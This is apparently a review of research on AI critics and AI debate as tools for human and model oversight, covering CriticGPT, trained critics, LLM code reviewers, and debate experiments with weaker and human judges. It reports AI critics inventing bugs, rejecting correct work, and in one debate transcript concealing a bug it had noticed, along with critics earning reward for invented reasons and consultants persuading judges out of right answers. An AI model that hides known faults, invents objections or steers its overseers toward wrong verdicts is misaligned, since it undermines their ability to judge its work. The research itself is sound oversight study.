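A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented bug or a nitpick, a complaint too trivial to be useful. Engineers describe this trade-off in terms of recall, the share of real bugs that a critic catches, and precision, the share of its complaints that are real.

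McAleese and colleagues made the trade-off adjustable. For each program they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total:

score = predicted reward + λ × number of passages criticised

Here λ is a bonus, set by the researchers, for each passage a critique faults. In a hypothetical example, one critique faults two passages and has a predicted reward of 1.0, while another faults five and has a predicted reward of 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. If λ is 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. Researchers can therefore make the same critic more cautious or more thorough, but a more thorough critic reports more problems that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would give the best training data.

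Training improved the trade-off between catching real bugs and raising invented or trivial ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs and nitpicked less than ChatGPT, and OpenAI says this is partly why the contractors preferred it. But both models still invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did.

The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it:

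| Who wrote the critique | How comprehensive | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Least | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much more than the contractor | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

The teams achieved a better balance than CriticGPT alone could at any setting of λ. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have worked mainly as a filter. Such filtering depends on people being able to recognise an invented fault.

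### Finding faults and grading answers

Raters in these experiments could check a critique of a summary against the original passage, and a critique of a program by tracing what the code does or running it. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because people can judge fairly objectively whether an alleged problem is real.

Summaries are less clear-cut, because raters can check the original passage for omissions but must judge whether an omission matters. Raters agreed only about 75% of the time when they compared critiques. Saunders and colleagues warned that critiques may not make sense as a training signal for more subjective tasks, because raters want different things and perhaps no answer is beyond criticism.

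Finding more real faults does not necessarily make grades more accurate. A rater might find a trivial omission in a good summary and mark it down too far, or find one small bug in a program and overlook a fatal one. The main experiments in both studies measured how many faults people or critics found. McAleese and colleagues evaluated CriticGPT on programs with known bugs, so their results do not show how often it would lead a rater to reject a sound program. Saunders and colleagues had no ground truth for the ordinary summaries, so the fall in the average grade from 5.6 to 4.9 could mean that raters judged better, or only that they had read more complaints.

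Both teams also tried to measure grading directly, with disappointing results. Saunders and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two answers and treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as correct. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, but model-written critiques brought small gains that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed so much labelling.

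McAleese and colleagues had a firmer standard, because they judged code by whether it passed tests. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, which had little advantage over the judge because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early version of the critic without the search over 28 candidates. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it does show that a critic can do well in tests of fault-finding without improving people's grades.

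McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve programming. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and 24% of these reviews substantially lowered the grade. When other contractors regraded flawless answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor grades only 6% of the time. This is the closest either study comes to testing the open-ended answers that moral questions call for. But the 24% applies only to answers CriticGPT had flagged, and some of the lower grades may be mistaken because nobody had established which answers were really flawed.

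### Trained critics since 2025

Much recent work trains critics to help other models revise their answers, which removes the need for human raters. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when a second model used its critique to write a program that passed the tests. On hard competition problems, the second model solved 7.88% at its first attempt, 8.36% after critiquing and revising its own work, and 11.76% after one critique from the trained critic. Revision after self-critique also broke about 23% of the programs that had been correct, compared with about 11% after the trained critic's advice.

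Rewarding a critic for successful revisions does not by itself teach it to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Critique-RL* (2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues tried several versions of this reward on school mathematics. Some produced critics that left too many wrong answers uncorrected. Another gave the largest reward for repairing wrong answers, but its critic also led the second model to abandon correct ones. Each critic became better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other. This resembles a shift in the threshold c more than a gain in sensitivity. The researchers got better results by first rewarding the critic for correct verdicts and then adding the reward for useful advice. Detecting faults and giving helpful feedback therefore seem to need separate training.

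In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that existing AI critics of mathematical solutions often failed by repeating a solution's reasoning and then approving it. They trained a critic on longer examples, in which a second critique checks each step in a different way or looks for mistakes in the first critique. This critic located errors much more accurately. A critic that only repeats a fluent moral argument would likewise be no use to a rater.

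Researchers have also trained AI critics not to invent faults. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a model to criticise mathematical proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1. The closer its score was to an expert's, the larger its reward, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The researchers therefore trained a second model to rate whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the critic's reward by that rating. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, with no loss of scoring accuracy. This may overstate the improvement, because the same model's ratings were part of the critic's reward. But the method is promising for ethics, because an expert could often tell whether an argument has an alleged gap without being sure of the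 right conclusion.

OpenAI's own later code reviewer favours precision. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. Its successor can read a whole code base and run programs, and they deliberately accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. By their reckoning, a comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

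P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If, for example, catching a real error is worth 5 units, checking a complaint uses up 1 and a false alarm does 2 units of further harm, the critic should raise a complaint only when the complaint is at least 43% likely to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues think that more false alarms are acceptable in automated checks used in training than in reviews that people read. A critique written for a rater fits both settings, because a person reads it and the resulting grade may be used to train a model.

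Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments, which suggests that many comments were useful. But people sometimes follow bad advice, and Trębacz and colleagues themselves call over-reliance a serious risk.

Models that review code still often reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that five models often rejected correct programs, and did so more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware designs, each pairing a correct design with a buggy one. In total, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of the models each missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%.

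GPT-4.1, for example, accepted only 1.8% of the buggy designs, compared with 3.5% for Claude Haiku 5.5. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8%. GPT-4.1 is therefore much stricter, but much worse at telling buggy designs from correct ones. Signal detection theory measures that ability as d', which these rates put at about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 3.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

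Mahmud also found a partial remedy. Three of the weaker models improved by 11 to 16 percentage points when they had to reason step by step before giving a verdict, but the same reasoning after the verdict did not help. This may explain Jin and Chen's result, because their prompts asked for the verdict first, so the models could only use the explanation to justify it.

Planted bugs can be easier or harder to catch than real ones. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs made by automatically changing a single element of the code. CriticGPT's contractors had planted subtler bugs, which people found harder to catch than natural ones. Researchers who plant errors in moral arguments could also make them too easy, by writing fallacies so crude that any critic would catch them.

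When the models correctly flagged a buggy design, they identified the real defect in 94% of their explanations. Their false alarms often came from misreading the programming language's rules or assuming requirements that were not in the specification. An engineer can catch an invented requirement by reading the specification, but a rater would have no such document to check if a critic faulted a sound moral answer for ignoring a duty that nobody has.

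## One critique compared with a full debate on code and logic puzzles

A debate takes more compute than a single critique because it adds replies. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether the replies are worth the extra compute. They gave judges the same answers with no help, with one critique and with a longer exchange. All the judges were language models, and human judges may respond differently, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found.

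### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

In each trial, a model called the proposer solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, states whether the solution is correct. A weaker model, the judge, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The critic may agree with the proposer, unlike in a debate where the two sides must disagree, but it must keep the position it takes.

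Consultancy is also milder here than usual. The consultant defends the solution that it wrote itself, so nobody makes it argue for an answer it would reject. The main conditions were:

- **Answer alone.** The judge sees the problem and the solution.
- **Consultancy.** The judge also reads two speeches by the proposer in defence of the solution.
- **One critique.** The judge sees the solution and the critic's first assessment of it.
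- **Full debate.** After that assessment, the proposer and the critic each give two speeches.

The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The judge could see the whole problem in both tasks, so the critic could not help by revealing a hidden document, as debaters do in some other experiments.

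### How the researchers scored the judges

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have had fairly high accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives sound and flawed answers equal weight however many there are of each. For each kind of answer, the score is

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts on that kind / (2 × correct verdicts on that kind + all wrong verdicts)

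and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are sound and 26 are flawed. A judge accepts 70 of the sound ones and rejects 10 of the flawed ones, making 20 mistakes. F1 is 140/160, or 0.88, for sound solutions and 20/40, or 0.50, for flawed ones, so macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.69. If the judge rejected 18 of the flawed solutions instead, accuracy would rise from 80% to 88% and macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.84. A judge that accepted everything would have a macro-F1 of only 0.43. The first two results are close to what one of the judges achieved with consultancy and debate, respectively.

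### Large gains on three pairings and none on two

The table shows each pairing of debaters and judge, how often each model solved the problems by itself, and how many points higher macro-F1 was with full debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
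| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer flawed solutions. False acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. These figures understate the improvement because they are percentages of all solutions. The next table shows false acceptances as a percentage of flawed solutions and false rejections as a percentage of correct ones for the larger Qwen pairing. These rates are approximate and calculated from the study's error counts.

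| What the judge saw | Flawed solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected | Sensitivity (d') | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64% | 6% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Consultancy | 61% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| One critique | 30% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Full debate | 33% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.83 |

With this critic, the judge accepted about half as many flawed solutions and rejected no more of the sound ones, so its sensitivity rose.

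The Opus judge, by contrast, was too strict when it saw only the answer, rejecting about 35% of the sound solutions. One critique nearly eliminated those mistakes but raised the judge's acceptance of flawed solutions from about 41% to 49%. With consultancy, it accepted about 70% of the flawed solutions. For this judge, debate therefore reduced false acceptance only relative to consultancy. For a developer whose raters now work without help, the relevant comparison is with the answer alone, where a critique can increase false acceptance even while it improves the judge's discernment.

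### What the replies added

One critique produced nearly all of the benefit. Compared with showing judges the answer alone, it raised macro-F1 by 18.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 17.7 for Gemini and 14.0 for Opus. A full debate left 94% to 99% of these judges' verdicts unchanged and did not significantly affect their scores. It also roughly doubled the text the models processed for each programming problem, from about 31,000 to 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

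The later speeches did not help the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, either. They turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, with no gain in macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues also gave the two Qwen judges a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution. This made no significant difference to the larger judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points. Having somebody independently examine the answer seems to matter more than giving the judge more argument to read.

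These models were not trained to debate, and their replies might be more useful if they had been. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that an extra round made up for a weaker judge when they used debate to train a model. The style of the exchange may matter too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked together to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 points worse. Elasky and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that untrained debaters waste their later turns, but much weaker evidence that every kind of reply is useless.

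### The critic's advantage over the judge

In all five pairings, the debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them. They solved between 60% and 74% of the problems and correctly assessed between 76% and 91% of the solutions. This difference can make a critic useful even if it is no better at solving problems than the proposer, but it doesn't by itself explain why the same procedure helped three judges and not the other two.

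Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge does from the answer alone. In the three successful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was roughly 12 to 20 points higher than the unaided judge's, going by the error counts, and a judge that saw the critique ended up within 3 points of the critic. The critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was only 0.7 points ahead of its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was about 6 points behind.

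Five pairings are too few to establish that the gain from debate depends on the gap between critic and judge, and the models differed in many other ways. A further test gives the idea some support, though. When the researchers used the critic model as the judge in the larger Qwen pairing, the score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the score with debate barely changed, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

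The wording of the judge's instructions had a similar effect. In the original prompt, the researchers warned the judge that the proposer's defence was biased and required it to trace the program itself. When they removed these and two related passages, the smaller judge did better with consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that made the judge less accurate when it heard only one side. They did not rerun the puzzles with simpler instructions, so the gains of 14 and 16 points there may also be too high.

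### Checking a claim or trusting testimony

The second condition is how the judge uses a critique. It can check an objection, for instance by running through the program with the input that the critic says will fail, or it can summarise what each side has said and decide whom to believe without checking the objection.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", which is whatever a verifier needs to evaluate the claim, such as a failing test or an internal contradiction. The critique is valid if the verifier upholds it within a fixed amount of effort. By this definition, "the program is wrong" becomes a critique only when it comes with a witness, such as an input for which the program prints Yes when the answer is No.

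Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the verdict was right and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, the judges did so in 78–100% of cases in every condition. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer, but in 16% after one critique. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61% to 25%. Having a critic seems to have made these two judges less likely to check for themselves.

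*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found much the same with a different kind of help. Model judges had to decide whether a cited document was still in force, and received a record of which documents had replaced which. When the researchers deleted entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone. When the researchers added a warning that nobody had checked the record or that it had gaps, three of the four judges performed much more as they had without any record, false alarms included. A warning may therefore reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't make judges better at telling outdated citations from current ones than they were without help.

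The evidence that checking is a separate requirement is weaker. The two judges that stopped checking were also the two whose critics had nothing useful to add, so we can't tell from five pairings which problem mattered. No person has yet confirmed the AI reviewer's labels, though a fall from 67% to 16% is probably too large to be only noise.

Telling a judge to check can also backfire. In one programming problem, both debaters correctly said the solution was right. The judge, which had been told to do its own trace of the code, rejected the program on the grounds that one line would corrupt the data, although the line directly above it prevents this. Critics made similar mistakes. One left out a step when tracing a correct program, got the wrong output, and repeated the same trace after the proposer had pointed out the omission. Critics wrongly objected to between 3.0% and 10.7% of all the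 programs but to less than 2% of the puzzle solutions, perhaps because it is easier to make a false account of what code does sound plausible.

### Two cases from the transcripts

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the study, illustrates success with a problem about trees. A tree here is a set of n linked points, or nodes, that branch out from a root. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The program receives n and a target s, and must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print No if that is impossible.

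The root's subtree always contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejects only targets s below n. With n = 3 and s = 3, the answer should be No because the smallest total is 5, but the program prints Yes and a tree whose total is 5. Anyone can confirm this in a minute without knowing how to solve the general problem. According to the post, the unaided judge tried only easy inputs and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the correct minimum and a failing case, and the judge checked it and changed the verdict.

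The full transcript in the paper's appendix does not match this account. The critic endorsed the program after trying a failing input, n = 2 and s = 2, and marking the wrong output as right. In the working notes printed with its first speech, it derived the correct minimum, suspected a bug and then resolved to defend its original position because its instructions did not allow it to change sides. The judge traced the case n = 3, s = 3 itself, though it may have taken the idea from the critic's notes, and ruled against both debaters. The counterexample was decisive, but the critic did not offer it as an objection, and the rule against changing sides led the critic to hide a fault it had noticed.

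The post's example of failure has a similar problem. The task was to find the fewest points on a grid that one must block to cut off everything within distance n of the centre. The critic said the program was wrong at n = 0, and the judge rejected the objection by citing a special case in the code. The judge was right, because the program in the transcript contains the special case and prints the right answer for n = 0. The critic's description does not match that program. The researchers, however, say that the program was wrong only at n = 0, that the critic was correct, and that the special case was not in the code.

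The program was still wrong. It rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by 4, so for n = 4 it prints 16, when the correct answer is 20. The critic accepted this formula, so it did not warn the judge about the error. The judge then compared the program's output with values from the same formula and found that they agreed. Elasky and colleagues call this kind of mistake "frame inheritance", which means adopting the proposer's way of seeing the problem and checking only within it. They found it in at least 89% of the judges' false acceptances on the puzzles.

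These discrepancies weaken the explanation of why debate worked, because it relies on readings of transcripts like these two. They do not affect the macro-F1 results, which come from hidden tests and exact grid comparisons.

### An audit before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate to grade a new kind of task. The developer takes a small sample of answers already known to be right or wrong and measures whether the critic classifies them better than the unaided judge. If it does, the developer runs short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either test fails, they expect extra rounds of argument to help little. The advice is sensible and easy to follow if a labelled sample exists. In all five pairings, the critic and judge came from the same model family and may share blind spots, so the audit should use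 the same critic and judge that will do the grading.

Faulty labels can make such an audit misleading. *Inference-time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On one set of programming tasks, the false acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% with the answer alone. The later paper attributes this to errors in the benchmark. An AI-assisted review flagged 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, most often because the instructions could reasonably be read in more than one way. In one task, the instructions counted both the first and last dates, but the test required a total one day shorter, so judges were marked wrong for accepting a program that followed the instructions.

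The researchers chose code and puzzles because a computer can verify the answers, and they present the extension to open-ended questions as a hypothesis. In their pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, and the judge had to grade only the answer. In one case the critic accepted the crucial step of a proof without checking it, and the benchmark still counted the solution as correct. The researchers suggest grading each step against a rubric instead, so that every item is a small claim the judge can check. The same approach could suit moral answers, if a moral objection can include anything as easy to check as n = 3, s = 3. In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues rewrote the forum post and added a mathematics setting that they say strengthens their results.

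## Human judges of AI debates

All the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were AI models. A person who grades an ethical answer usually has a view of the question before reading any argument about it. Two recent experiments asked human judges what they believed about the question before showing them an AI debate. These experiments build on earlier studies that asked judges about stories they had not read, so the judges had no opinion to defend.

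### Debates about stories

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one and to pick supporting quotations. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story and the two answers. Workers who also saw the quotations did better, but adding the arguments did not help further.

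Perhaps the arguments didn't help because they included no rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments or rebuttals and 72.2% with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Results improved when judges could not read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. The debaters could read the full story and show judges short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage disappeared (78% with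 debate, 80% with consultancy). GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom engaged with its opponent's points.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between AI models made human judges more accurate. The debaters drafted 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In tests with model judges, accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters and fell with more persuasive consultants.

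Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on a wider range of questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they found that debate offered little benefit over asking the judge directly when nothing was hidden from the judge, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

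### Why hidden information matters

A judge who cannot see the story starts out close to guessing, so almost any honest information helps. A debater can settle a dispute by quoting a sentence that the opponent cannot explain away. Even unsupported claims are more credible in a debate, because the opponent can refute a false one with a quotation. Michael and colleagues suggest this is why their human debaters did better than consultants despite quoting less of the story per round.

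Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Someone rating an ethical answer usually sees the whole case, including any faulty step like the one in the hospital answer. This is closer to the conditions in which Kenton and colleagues found little benefit. Some moral disputes depend on facts that a debater could supply, such as whether patients want to hear about harmless errors. But a survey of patients would not settle whether keeping such errors from them is respectful.

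Judges in the story experiments also had almost no prior beliefs about the answers. In 97% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge began with between 35% and 65% confidence in either answer. They warn that they did not test judges with strong views and that debate may work differently on political or ethical questions. Even so, in 29% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the dishonest debater had exploited the judge's false intuition.

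### Mainstream and skeptical judges on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people do hold strong views. They recruited as judges 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms.

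Each judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The models could cite web sources, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could not consult the sources themselves. At the end, the judge gave a second verdict and confidence rating. After removing unusable sessions, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

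| Judges | Accuracy with debate, before and after | Accuracy with consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report a 10-point advantage for debate in final accuracy. Judges started 1.8 points higher in the debate sessions, so the difference between the changes in accuracy is 8.3 points.

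Debate's advantage over consultancy among skeptics is doubtful. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2 for the 4.7-point difference in their final accuracy, while a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The text's value is much more plausible, since a simple comparison of 69.0% of 216 sessions with 64.3% of 221 sessions gives a p-value of about 0.3. Skeptics improved with both debate and consultancy, but the experiment doesn't establish that debate helped them more. It also doesn't establish that debate's advantage differed between the two groups (p = 0.13 for the interaction).

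### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

Accuracy can rise because judges correct their mistakes or because they stop abandoning right answers. Rahman and colleagues call a change from a right verdict to a wrong one a harmful reversal. The next table shows the number of sessions with each kind of change among the mainstream judges, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Mainstream judges' verdicts | Debate (232 sessions) | Consultancy (227 sessions) |
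|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 129 | 92 |
| Right before, wrong after | 20 | 52 |
| Wrong before, right after | 36 | 35 |
| Wrong before and after | 47 | 48 |

Debate and consultancy corrected almost the same number of mistakes (36 and 35 out of 83), but debate led to fewer harmful reversals (20, compared with 52 for consultancy). Among skeptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

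In the consultancy sessions, one capable advocate often talked judges out of a right answer. Across both groups, judges who began with the right answer switched about half the time (71 of 140 sessions) when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time (62 of 83 sessions) when the consultant argued for the right one. They were somewhat more receptive to the truth, but not nearly enough to make a lone advocate safe. A critic that must find fault with every answer would put a rater in much the same position whenever the answer was sound.

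Confidence before the debate also mattered. Among judges who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that an opponent helps judges correct mistakes they are confident about. Debate did help judges keep right answers they were confident about. They abandoned 13% of these after a debate and 27% after a consultancy.

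Debate also brought the judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A judge who is 90% sure and wrong adds 0.81 to the total, while one who is 90% sure and right adds only 0.01. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, and consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. So after a consultancy, the judges' stated confidence was a worse guide than no information at all. After a debate it was slightly better than that, though people who reported more than 80% confidence were still too sure of themselves.

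### Doubts about the COVID-19 comparison

Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then kept 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, selecting those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Careful people may be harder to talk out of a right answer. The judges had also already questioned an AI that was wrong about half the time, which could have made them warier. Either effect would reduce harmful reversals, and debate's advantage rests on having fewer of them.

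The selected judges were not much more accurate at the start, so greater knowledge is an unlikely explanation. But a fair comparison would assign judges to debate or consultancy at random. It would also include a group that reconsidered each claim without AI, since some of the improvement from 63.2% to 70.1% may come from extra thought.

Another problem is that judges' general beliefs were only weakly related to their mistakes. Before seeing any AI argument, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the claims and skeptics about 61%. The judges had strong beliefs about the pandemic, but not necessarily about the specific claims they judged. Some claims had little bearing on the dispute between the two camps, such as the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure. People on both sides could accept others. For example, someone who distrusts all masks and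 someone who trusts surgical masks could both accept that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

### Ten topics that few people know well

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tied the questions more closely to general beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements to match. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should find it plausible that in the 1970s the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight. The true statement in that pair was that the United States banned such flights. Before the debates,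 people's specific answers matched their general beliefs about 67% of the time.

The researchers analyzed the answers of 507 people across five experimental conditions. Each participant:

1. chose between the two general statements on one topic;
2. chose between two specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100;
3. read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words each, or questioned a single consultant;
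4. chose between specific statements again.

Each judge took part in only one debate or consultancy, so they could not become warier with practice. In one condition, the last question was about a different specific point on the same topic, to test whether people had changed their general view.

| Condition | People | Accuracy, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
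| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% → 48.75% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a different question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

The rise in accuracy with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). When the final question was different, accuracy was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers to related questions, but their data are also consistent with no transfer. Of the three conditions, consultancy increased confidence the most, but it did not increase accuracy.

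Among the 45 people in the debate condition who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but most still chose the false specific statement after the debate. Their average confidence rose from 61 to 70.

These judges could not look anything up, and the debaters could tell them things they did not know. In the supersonic debate, one debater said that Concorde, a British and French airliner, had carried passengers from 1976. For a judge who thought supersonic airliners had never worked, that fact is nearly as decisive as a quotation from a story the judge cannot see. The researchers suggest that debate may help most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to change an existing belief.

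The same debate also shows a weakness in the materials. The debater arguing for the true statement said that a 1973 ban had "directly constrained a functioning market", even though it also said that Concorde's passenger service began three years later. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts checked them. A careful judge might have objected to the dates and received no credit for it.

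### How much the low start explains

The people in the debate condition began at 41.3%, which is below the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin and ten points below the consultancy group. A group that starts low has more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to lose. The overall change is

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a − p × b

where p is the share of judges who start with the right answer, a is the share of mistaken judges who switch to the right answer, and b is the share of correct judges who switch to the wrong one.

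Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 (about 35%) switched to the right one. Of the 38 who started with the right answer, 4 (about 11%) switched to the wrong one. If these rates had stayed the same and the group had started at 51.25% accuracy, as the consultancy group did, accuracy would have risen by about 12 points instead of 16. On this calculation, roughly a quarter of the gain comes from the group's low starting accuracy.

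The formula also helps to reconcile the two experiments. With the same a and b and a starting accuracy of 63.2%, as in the COVID-19 debates, it predicts a gain of 6.3 points. Rahman and colleagues observed 6.9. The larger gain in the later experiment is therefore no evidence that its debates were better or that unfamiliar topics suit debate better. With these rates, debate would do more harm than good for any group that started above about 77%. (Only 23 people switched in either direction, so the rates are rough. They may also differ for people who know more.)

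The debate probably did move people toward the truth, and the low start probably doesn't explain the entire gain. Of the 92 people, 54 started wrong. If the debate had merely made people reconsider, and those who started right had been as likely to switch as those who started wrong, about 13 or 14 of the 23 changes would have been corrections. Instead, 19 were, which would happen by luck only about 1.4% of the time.

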